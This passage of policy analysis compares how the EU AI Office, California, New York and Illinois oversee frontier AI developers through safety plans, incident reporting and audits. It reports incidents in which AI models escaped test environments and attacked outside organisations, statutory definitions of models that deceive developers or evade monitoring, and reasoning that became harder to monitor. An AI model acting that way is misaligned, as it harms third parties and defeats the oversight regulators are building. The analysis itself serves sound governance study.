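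The Code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less reluctant to file one. These deadlines don't apply to near misses, though a company may have to revise its plan or its model report after one.

### What signing changes

Signing the Code is optional, but companies must meet the duties in Article 55 either way. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways would get, according to its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories also join the Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the Code. The Office set up the taskforce at the start of February 2026, according to the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026).

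Signing the Code does not protect a company from enforcement, and following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. A company could follow the Code carefully and still be found not to have reduced a particular risk enough.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed. So have many smaller companies, although the safety chapter matters only to the few that develop the most advanced models. xAI signed only that chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. The newsletter reported 29 signatories in February and noted two major absences, Meta and the Chinese developers.

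If its models meet the threshold, Meta still has to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure its systems. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says it can use "other appropriate methods" to show this. Meta has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods satisfy Article 55, without an agreed checklist. The Code's deadlines don't bind it either. The Code allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach, while the Act requires Meta to report one "without undue delay". This gives Meta more freedom but also more legal risk, because it can't be sure how the Office will interpret that phrase.

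### The powers in force since August 2026

Four articles of the Act give the Commission its main powers over these companies, and the AI Office exercises them. Article 91 lets the Commission request documents and information. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and demand access to do so. Article 93 lets it require corrective measures, including that the company restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 lets it impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

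The European Commission says on its AI Act help site that it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves its formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough. These dialogues had been under way for a year before August.

The Office can also learn about problems that a company doesn't report. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on a general-purpose model and suspect its developer of breaking the rules.

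### The steps taken so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but the press had already reported the requests on 26 August.

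The Commission sent letters about safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and a separate set about copyright and training data to about 20 companies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave these figures in October, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. They fit the total of more than 30 companies that a Commission spokesman had given Borak for *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

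Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission used the safety letters to ask how companies protect their models and buildings so that neither people nor AI can steal a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor use after release. The letters are an early form of verification, because these questions test whether a company does what its plan promises. Virkkunen said some developers got no letter because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

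Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Legal accounts differ on what happens to a company that ignores one. Euractiv writes that the Commission would send a second request and could fine the company only if it ignored that too. Mondaq writes more broadly that Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a request.

On 9 October Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. Five days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to incidents in the summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic models had attacked outside organisations. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

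These were probably the same requests as in the August letters, because Virkkunen listed the same topics (security, outside evaluation and monitoring of use), although several outlets called this a new investigation. Mondaq describes such requests as a preliminary tool used before formal proceedings. They appear to be the only formal step against frontier developers that the Commission had announced by early December. It had announced no Article 92 evaluation, corrective measure or fine.

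### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

The summer incidents happened during tests, so they also raised the question of whether the Act covers testing. Some lawyers argue that it applies only to models on the market, a dispute Constantin (2026) also notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules to the testing phase itself, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

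The official's reading has some support in the text, since Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. But under this reading, the Act would not cover a company with careless containment until something escaped, and the AI Office would most want to inspect the containment before then.

The Code is clearer on this point. Signatories agree to assess and reduce risks across the "entire model lifecycle", including development before release, and to secure unreleased models. As signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to manage risks during testing, whatever a court decides about the Act. But the Code is voluntary, and if the Act does not cover testing, it is unclear how the Commission could punish a company for breaking that promise.

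### Who does the checking

To judge a plan well, the AI Office needs people who can find flaws in a frontier developer's tests. In July the Commission appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on the safety and verification of AI systems, as its Lead Scientific Adviser. It also has a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the Code. Virkkunen convened the panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which companies had lost control of AI agents. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel first met in person on 23 November.

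An advisory panel of sixty experts can give good advice, but it cannot replace a permanent team that tests models every week. The Commission says it has set up the structures and skills it needs to use its powers. Its July announcement does not include the number of the Office's own staff who can test a frontier model, and without an Article 92 evaluation there is no public example of their work.

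Virkkunen has said that the models are becoming harder to evaluate, and that evaluating them takes a high level of expertise and enough time. She said this is why the Commission sent companies guidance with the August letters on how outsiders should evaluate a model. Relying on outside evaluators lets a small office cover more models, but it also makes the quality of the Office's oversight depend on people the companies choose.

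### Definitions that the companies chose

Even a well-staffed office might be checking companies against standards the companies set themselves. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that developers still decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. The Code specifies the stages at which developers should disclose something, but in her view it lets them define what is relevant and how much justification is enough.

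The companies' influence goes back to the drafting of the Code, which built on practices that some of them already followed. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the measures in the third draft with practices that leading companies had adopted voluntarily. Building on these practices was not necessarily a flaw, since the companies had the experience, but it means the drafters did not start from an independent standard.

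Martino Lena takes two of her examples from OpenAI's report on Astra. When OpenAI tested Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could do the task but was unwilling. She finds this choice defensible because it overstates the danger, but objects that OpenAI presented a value judgement as a technical method and was not required to disclose this.

The Code addresses this problem more fully than she acknowledges. Signatories must use testing methods that minimise the risk of underestimating a model, and must tell the AI Office how they scored each relevant test. A company that made its model look weaker by counting refusals as failures would have to disclose that scoring choice and would have trouble defending it.

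OpenAI reported that monitoring Astra's reasoning had become more difficult and less reliable, and released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. The Code lists reasoning that humans find harder to read as something a company should tell the Office about, so the Office should have known. But the Code sets no limit on how much loss of readability is acceptable, and OpenAI decided that for itself.

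A company can fully follow its own plan and definitions and still breach Article 55, because the duty to reduce systemic risks comes from the Act. The AI Office can use Article 92 to test a model by its own methods, and Article 93 to demand safeguards that the company's plan does not include. The guidance on outside evaluation is a small sign that the Office has begun to write its own definitions.

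This reply works in principle, but only if the Office is willing to judge a risk too high even when it is acceptable under the company's own criteria. The Office has not yet done so publicly. When it does, it will need a reason that holds up in court against a company that knows far more about the model than the Office does.

Martino Lena proposes a more modest remedy. At the next revision of the Code, the AI Office would publish its own list of the points in a model's life cycle at which a developer has to make a value judgement. Each company would then record what it chose at each point and why. The Office would not prescribe the choices, but it could see which companies were outliers and ask them to explain their choices. This seems worth trying because it would make plans easier to compare without fixing thresholds that soon become outdated. It would still leave open what the Office should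 do when an outlier's explanation is well written but inadequate.

Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies. Staff on site could watch tests and would see results that a company left out of its report. They would be especially useful before release, when the Office currently has little beyond the plan. The legal basis is uncertain. The power Mondaq describes, to inspect premises and interview people, covers certain AI systems, such as products that a developer builds on its own model, but not the models themselves. Martino Lena considers access necessary but insufficient, and she is probably right. An embedded team could check whether a company had followed its plan, but it would need an outside standard to judge whether the plan was good enough.

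## California: plans that companies publish and must follow

California requires large frontier developers to publish safety plans and can fine those that don't follow them. Governor Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. Californians can read most of a company's plan, but no state body is responsible for judging whether it is adequate. In the EU, the AI Office receives full plans, while the public may see only a summary.

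### Who the law covers

SB 53 uses the usual threshold of 10^26 computing operations and also covers companies that have only started to train such a model. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, the count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and respect whistleblowers' rights, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

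A plan has to deal with "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm has to come about in one of these ways:

- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
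- the model evades the control of its developer or user

Harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere doesn't count, and neither does a fall in share prices. Unlike the EU's Code of Practice, the law has no category for harmful manipulation.

### What companies must publish

A large developer's plan must describe how the company approaches ten topics:

- using national and international standards and industry best practice
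- setting capability thresholds and testing whether a model has reached them
- applying safeguards based on the results
- reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house
- using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the plan
- securing the weights of unreleased models
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that all this happens
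- managing risks from its own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight

The law sets no thresholds and names no tests. A company could probably satisfy the requirement about outsiders by explaining that it rarely uses them.

The company must review the plan at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, so it can change the plan before telling the public. For example, a company that can't finish a promised test in time could drop the test from its plan on 1 March, release the model on 2 March, and publish the change on 31 March. The law doesn't forbid this, though the company would have to justify the change publicly.

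Companies can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. They must also keep the full text for five years, but they don't have to send it to the state.

A large developer must also publish a transparency report, which can be a section of a model card, by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and any other steps the developer took to follow its plan.

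### What companies must tell the state

Transparency reports cover only models that a company makes available to others. Large developers send summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's disaster response. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

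All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, which can be the police. The law counts four kinds of event:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
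- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

This definition is narrow. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the developer generally doesn't have to report the theft to California, whereas signatories to the EU's Code must report it within five days.

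The law protects whistleblowers whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors every quarter. If an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure.

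### Nobody approves the plan

A large developer must publish its plan on its website, and the law then requires it to comply with that plan. The developer doesn't need anyone's approval before the plan takes effect, and it doesn't have to submit the plan to the Office of Emergency Services.

Only the Attorney General can enforce these requirements, by suing for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A company can be liable for failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance, or departing from its plan. For a company that only just counts as large, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue, while the maximum EU fine is at least 3%.

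Legislators considered a stronger check on whether developers follow their plans. *SB 53*, an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes amendments that would have required yearly outside audits. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no audit requirement, so the Attorney General has to learn of a breach from public documents, incident reports, whistleblowers or an investigation.

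### Do binding plans become vaguer?

If a state can punish a company only for breaking its own promises, the company has a reason to promise less. The Attorney General can check whether a company kept a promise to "run tests A and B and not release a model that fails either," but has almost nothing to check if the company promised only to "run appropriate tests and consider the results." The law could therefore expose a careful company with a precise plan to more legal risk than a careless one with a vague plan. Coglianese and Lazer's model of planning supports this conclusion.

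The first public dispute under SB 53 was over vague wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its safety plan, the Preparedness Framework, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The model was rated High in cybersecurity, and the framework required such models to have safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place.

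OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and that this model lacked it. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company conceded its wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's safety report. OpenAI also said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, considered the wording unambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

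OpenAI wrote that version of its plan in April 2025, before SB 53 passed, so the law can't have caused the ambiguity. But developers can learn from the dispute that ambiguous wording can be useful to them.

OpenAI names its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, not the older Preparedness Framework, as its plan under California law. It still uses the Preparedness Framework, including for practices that go beyond legal requirements. OpenAI has therefore separated its account of what the law requires from its broader account of its practices.

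The new document is looser than the old one in important places. OpenAI doesn't tie safeguards to its new risk tiers in the same way it tied them to the old document's High and Critical levels. It promises "appropriate" safeguards and says it won't release a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", a term it doesn't define. It says it "may" consult outside experts.

But OpenAI promises more in other parts of the document, where it describes three tiers for loss of control, with examples of what a model can do at each. The EU's Code is probably much of the reason, because OpenAI uses the same document as the public summary of its EU plan. OpenAI has to satisfy the AI Office, so it can't easily reduce the plan to a page of generalities for California.

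Anthropic also revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* after January, loosening its pledge on safeguards but defining its research threshold more precisely. It said it loosened the pledge mainly because of competition, so neither change is good evidence about the effect of SB 53.

Defenders of the law can also point to its ban on misleading statements, which covers everything a frontier developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI claimed to have applied a safeguard from the Preparedness Framework and hadn't, it could be liable even if that document is not the plan the law requires. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The Attorney General could also argue that the Preparedness Framework meets the law's definition of a frontier AI framework, whatever OpenAI calls it. If that argument fails, the 30-day rule won't require OpenAI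 to justify the changes in the rewrite that Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

The objection seems right about the incentive, but there isn't enough evidence yet that plans are generally becoming vaguer. The clearest change so far is one company's separate, more cautious plan for regulators. A $1 million fine is small for companies of this size, so lawyers may worry more about bad publicity and private plaintiffs using a broken promise in court. A legal minimum for what plans must promise would weaken the incentive, since no company could reduce its risk by promising less than the minimum. OpenAI argued in August that California's rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026).

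### The Midas Project's September allegation

In September the Midas Project again accused OpenAI of breaking the law, this time based on the new plan. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the group counted at least three violations, involving the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

The plan covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Forlini, OpenAI had committed to giving each new model a tier from one to three in every category. None of the three model cards mentioned these tiers or had sections matching the four categories. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which doesn't cover loss of control.

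OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and again called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. Neither the Attorney General nor the Office of Emergency Services appears to have announced a finding on the allegation. In November, the Attorney General sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, claiming unfair competition and public nuisance, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

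OpenAI commits to less than Forlini says. It writes that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it has set none for manipulation. The law also doesn't list manipulation as a way a catastrophe could happen, so that part of the complaint is weak. The complaint about cyberattacks seems to be mostly about labels. OpenAI publicly rated Astra as Critical, and its definition of Critical closely resembles Tier 3 in the new plan.

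Loss of control is the most serious part of the allegation. In the plan, OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and publishes details of its assessments when it launches a model. The phrase "where appropriate and practicable" applies to the use of tiers, not to these estimates. If OpenAI made the estimates, SB 53 required it to publish a summary with each release, and if it didn't make them, it seems to have departed from its plan.

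OpenAI could argue that its report on Astra did summarise its loss-of-control assessment. The report discussed the model's alignment and how hard it had become to monitor its reasoning, and the law doesn't prescribe headings. A court would have to decide whether a reader could find the assessment and its result in that discussion. If the court sided with the Midas Project and counted one violation per release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

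The Midas Project could make this complaint only because the plan was public and named its categories. A company could avoid a similar complaint by doing the assessments it promised, or by removing the category from its plan at the next review and publishing a justification.

### What SB 813 and AB 1405 add

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on outside auditors, Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) and Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405). The laws regulate who may carry out an audit but do not require developers to get one, despite the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. According to that article, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state could not expect the industry to "grade its own homework".

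AB 1405 applies to audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, which would include an audit of compliance with SB 53. From 1 January 2029, only auditors registered with the state's Government Operations Agency may offer or carry out such audits. The main rules, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, are:

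- auditors may not have a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity
- they may not evaluate their own earlier work
- they may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months
- they must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years
- each report must describe the audit's limits, the deficiencies it found with ways to fix them, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards

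The last requirement could give the Attorney General the kind of evidence that SB 53 does not provide. But a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to order an audit.

SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of auditors called Independent Verification Organizations, which must show the state that they have expertise in assessing AI risks. If somebody sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This gives companies some reason to pay for an audit, although it isn't clear how much weight courts will give it. The state must also try to avoid duplicate work by accepting audits that companies have had under substantially similar standards.

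Even a strict and independent auditor has little to check if a plan promises only "appropriate" tests. SB 813 may eventually help, because the state will convene working groups to identify AI safety standards, according to the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. Auditors could then compare a plan with standards that the company didn't write.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. It argued that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, which could further fragment AI rules. OpenAI supported both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

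Newsom soon wanted to move faster. On 18 September he signed an executive order that brought some deadlines forward by about a year. The state must publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two different dates for opening the register of auditors, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The order also told the Government Operations Agency to make recommendations by 16 November 2026 on whether:

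- verification organisations should work on site at frontier developers
- they should verify the developers' safety plans, transparency reports and risk assessments
- the state should verify a "kill switch" for frontier models
- companies should have to report more loss-of-control events

Any of these would go well beyond what the two new laws provide.

### Choices that California still has to make

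SB 53 leaves many choices to the people who carry it out. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, names three early ones that will shape how California manages AI risks for years: which companies the law should cover, how detailed their plans should be, and how the state should sort incident reports. These choices also matter outside California because New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

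Several of the authors have a stake in the approach. Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped produce the 2025 California report that recommended "trust but verify", and Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic. Another author, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, so the office has at least one employee who knows the problems well.

Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The present limits could miss companies in two ways. A developer may train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, as critics of SB 1047 warned. Or it may raise billions from investors but sell very little, which would make it a frontier developer that doesn't have to write a plan. A test based on a model's abilities would catch more of these cases. However,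 the law directs the Department to prefer definitions that a company can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify, and simple numerical limits meet both criteria more easily.

The level of detail in plans is harder to change because the law doesn't give any agency an explicit power to write rules about what a plan must contain. The only regulations it mentions would let companies meet its incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard. More detailed plans would therefore have to come from new legislation, voluntary guidance, or a court ruling that a vague plan didn't properly describe one of the ten topics. The Attorney General could bring such a case without proving that the company broke any promise, and a win would make it legally risky for companies to publish vague plans.

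The Office of Emergency Services must review every incident report from a developer and may review reports from the public. It can pass them to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The law doesn't specify which reports to prioritize or when to raise the alarm. A report that arrives on the fifteenth day may also be too late to limit the damage. Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It won't if the law's definition of an incident excludes most escapes and thefts in which nobody gets hurt, however well the Office sorts the reports it receives.

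## New York and Illinois: an oversight office and outside auditors

New York and Illinois copied most of California's law, and each added a check that California's law lacks. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act creates a state office that can write rules. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, though the Illinois audits start a year later. A safety plan has to cover the same ten topics in all three states.

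### What New York dropped and what it added

The RAISE Act changed a lot before it became law. The bill of mid-2025 would have barred a company from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable" risk of catastrophe. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also describes a duty to show state officials the unredacted plan and a yearly outside audit, although Phillips-Robins and Singer had found no audit requirement in the bill in July 2025. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains none of these three provisions.

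New York's Act creates the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator for banks and insurers. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, DIGIT may adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the Act. It may also consider requiring companies to report or publish more, including information after an incident, and to send DIGIT their safety plans.

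No California agency has an explicit power like this. DIGIT could use it to require companies to hand over their plans, which would restore part of what the legislature removed. The two states require plans to cover the same topics, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the required plans identical, but the wording differs slightly. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. DIGIT could probably also address vague plans with a rule specifying how much detail is enough, for instance that a plan must name the tests for each threshold.

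It is less clear that DIGIT could set the thresholds itself. The Act refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so a company would argue that the choice is its own. DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rules by early December. For now, guidance from the Department of Financial Services sets quarterly deadlines for companies to summarise the risks of models they use internally, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A company needs DIGIT's agreement to use a different schedule, whereas in California it can choose its own.

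The Act requires DIGIT to review developers' incident reports but not their safety plans. It also gives DIGIT no express power to inspect a company or test its models. Whether DIGIT reviews safety plans therefore depends on what it decides to do and whom it can hire.

New York's oversight office, DIGIT, is small so far. In September, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, as deputy director for the RAISE Act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Staff from the wider department were already working on the law, and more hires were due to follow. Gilman had been general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, a security and compliance company. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports a state budget of $10.4 million for carrying out the Act, which has to cover computer systems as well as staff. The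 office may also have to divide its time between safety plans and other work. National Law Review (2026) reports that when Hochul proposed DIGIT in January, she wanted it to coordinate online safety and technology policy across the state.

### Registration

Large frontier developers must register with DIGIT by 1 January 2027, through a portal that opened on 10 November. The main requirement is a disclosure statement with:

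- the company's names and addresses
- its owners (anyone with 5% or more of a privately held company, including people who held that much in the past five years, but only owners of 50% or more if the company is publicly traded)
- three people whom the state can contact with questions

Companies renew the statement every two years, or sooner if something material changes. DIGIT will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

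The Act forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the Act lists no grounds on which DIGIT could refuse a statement because the company's plan is weak. If a company doesn't file, DIGIT can, after a hearing, fine it only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, and collect any fees it owes. A state spokesperson declined to explain how New York would act against companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers (2026).

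The fees may matter more than the form. Large developers share the cost of running the scheme, so DIGIT doesn't depend on any one developer's goodwill. If five companies split $10.4 million equally, each would pay about $2 million a year.

### Faster reports and higher penalties

A frontier developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to DIGIT, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe one has. A company that reaches that point at noon on a Friday must report by noon on Monday. It can amend its report when it learns more. For an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours, as in California.

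But New York uses the same narrow definition of an incident, so the shorter deadline won't bring in reports of thefts and escapes that hurt nobody.

New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. California's limit is $1 million per violation. If the Midas Project's September complaint against OpenAI had arisen under New York law, and a court had found one violation for each of the three releases, the maximum would have been $7 million ($1 million + $3 million + $3 million) instead of $3 million. This assumes the second and third violations would count as "subsequent" without an earlier judgment, which a court would have to decide.

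On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to enforce the Act and other AI safety laws. She chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, to lead it, and was still hiring staff, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit will need information from people inside the companies, and James's office has encouraged them to provide it, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). But the RAISE Act doesn't protect whistleblowers, so an employee who comes forward has to rely on other laws.

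### The research centre at Binghamton

On the day the portal opened, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). The Paypers reports that the center will test advanced AI systems and work with DIGIT to review companies' safety plans. More than 80 New York scientists will contribute, using computers from Empire AI, a $500 million partnership between the state and private funders, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

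The centre has $55 million in funding. Tom Secunda, a Bloomberg co-founder who studied at Binghamton, led a group of donors who gave $30 million, and SUNY is adding $25 million for research, according to Hoodline's *New York Unveils Nation's First Independent AI Research Center at SUNY Binghamton* (2026). Frontier developers' fees to DIGIT don't fund the centre, at least under this arrangement. But more than half of the money is private, so it would help to know whether any donor has a large stake in an AI company.

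If DIGIT uses the centre well, it could draw on more technical expertise than a new state office could hire. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* quotes the centre's co-chair, Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech, on studying how to stop AI agents from escaping their test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic had a similar problem this summer.

Access will be harder because, as Engadget points out, the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. Its researchers can try to get past the filters on a released model and compare the results with the company's claims. They can't test a model used only inside a company, or the full cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without the company's permission. The RAISE Act doesn't mention the centre, so it gives the researchers no right to see redacted test results.

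DIGIT may pass incident reports and summaries of internal risks to "other governmental entities". A state university might count as one, and these documents could become the centre's best source of private information. But the Act requires DIGIT to limit access to reports on internal use, and companies would probably object to sharing them with 80 academics. The Act also doesn't specify what happens if the centre considers a plan inadequate. DIGIT could ask the company for an explanation or refer the matter to the Attorney General, who would still need to show a violation of the law.

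### The audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must have an independent third party audit its compliance every year. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the requirement applies. For example, if its revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, it will become a large developer on 1 January 2029 and have until 1 April.

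Sources differ on what the auditor examines. DLA Piper (2026) describes audits of AI models, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the requirement an annual compliance audit, which seems to be correct. A compliance auditor checks whether the company ran the tests in its plan and applied the safeguards that the results called for. An auditor of the model would test it independently and might find a danger that the company's tests had missed.

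SB 315 sets detailed requirements for auditors' competence, for screening out conflicts of interest and for publishing audit reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It also has rules on access and record keeping, according to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The publishing requirements should let the public learn something from each audit, though a published report can leave out much of what the auditor saw.

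A bad audit finding would mainly serve as evidence for the Illinois Attorney General, who alone can enforce the law. The maximum penalties are the same as in New York. The finding itself doesn't appear to carry a penalty or force a company to withdraw a model. If a developer publicly claimed to have followed its plan and an auditor then found otherwise, the Attorney General could also examine whether the claim was misleading. Employees can supply evidence too, through the Attorney General's existing hotline for workers.

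Illinois has also tried to stop a weaker federal standard from replacing its audits. All three states have a deemed-compliance clause, which lets a company satisfy state requirements (in New York, the incident-reporting requirements) by meeting an equivalent federal standard. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that in Illinois, the federal standard must also require outside audits at least as rigorous as the state's. Congress could still override the state law directly.

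### The case for auditing safety plans

Legislators in Michigan and California had considered mandatory audits before Illinois adopted them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the Illinois timetable gives auditors about a year and a half to build expertise. The California proposal would have given them until 2030.

An audit could help resolve disputes like the one over OpenAI's loss-of-control assessments. Outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had skipped the assessment for Astra or only described it under another heading. An auditor could ask for the assessment, check its date and talk to the people who wrote it. This wouldn't take much expertise in AI and would establish the most important fact in the dispute.

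An audit can also catch failures that outsiders wouldn't think to look for, such as the late and incomplete tests that Anthropic disclosed from the first year of its plan. A less open company could keep such lapses private under California's law, but in Illinois it would have to let an outside auditor check.

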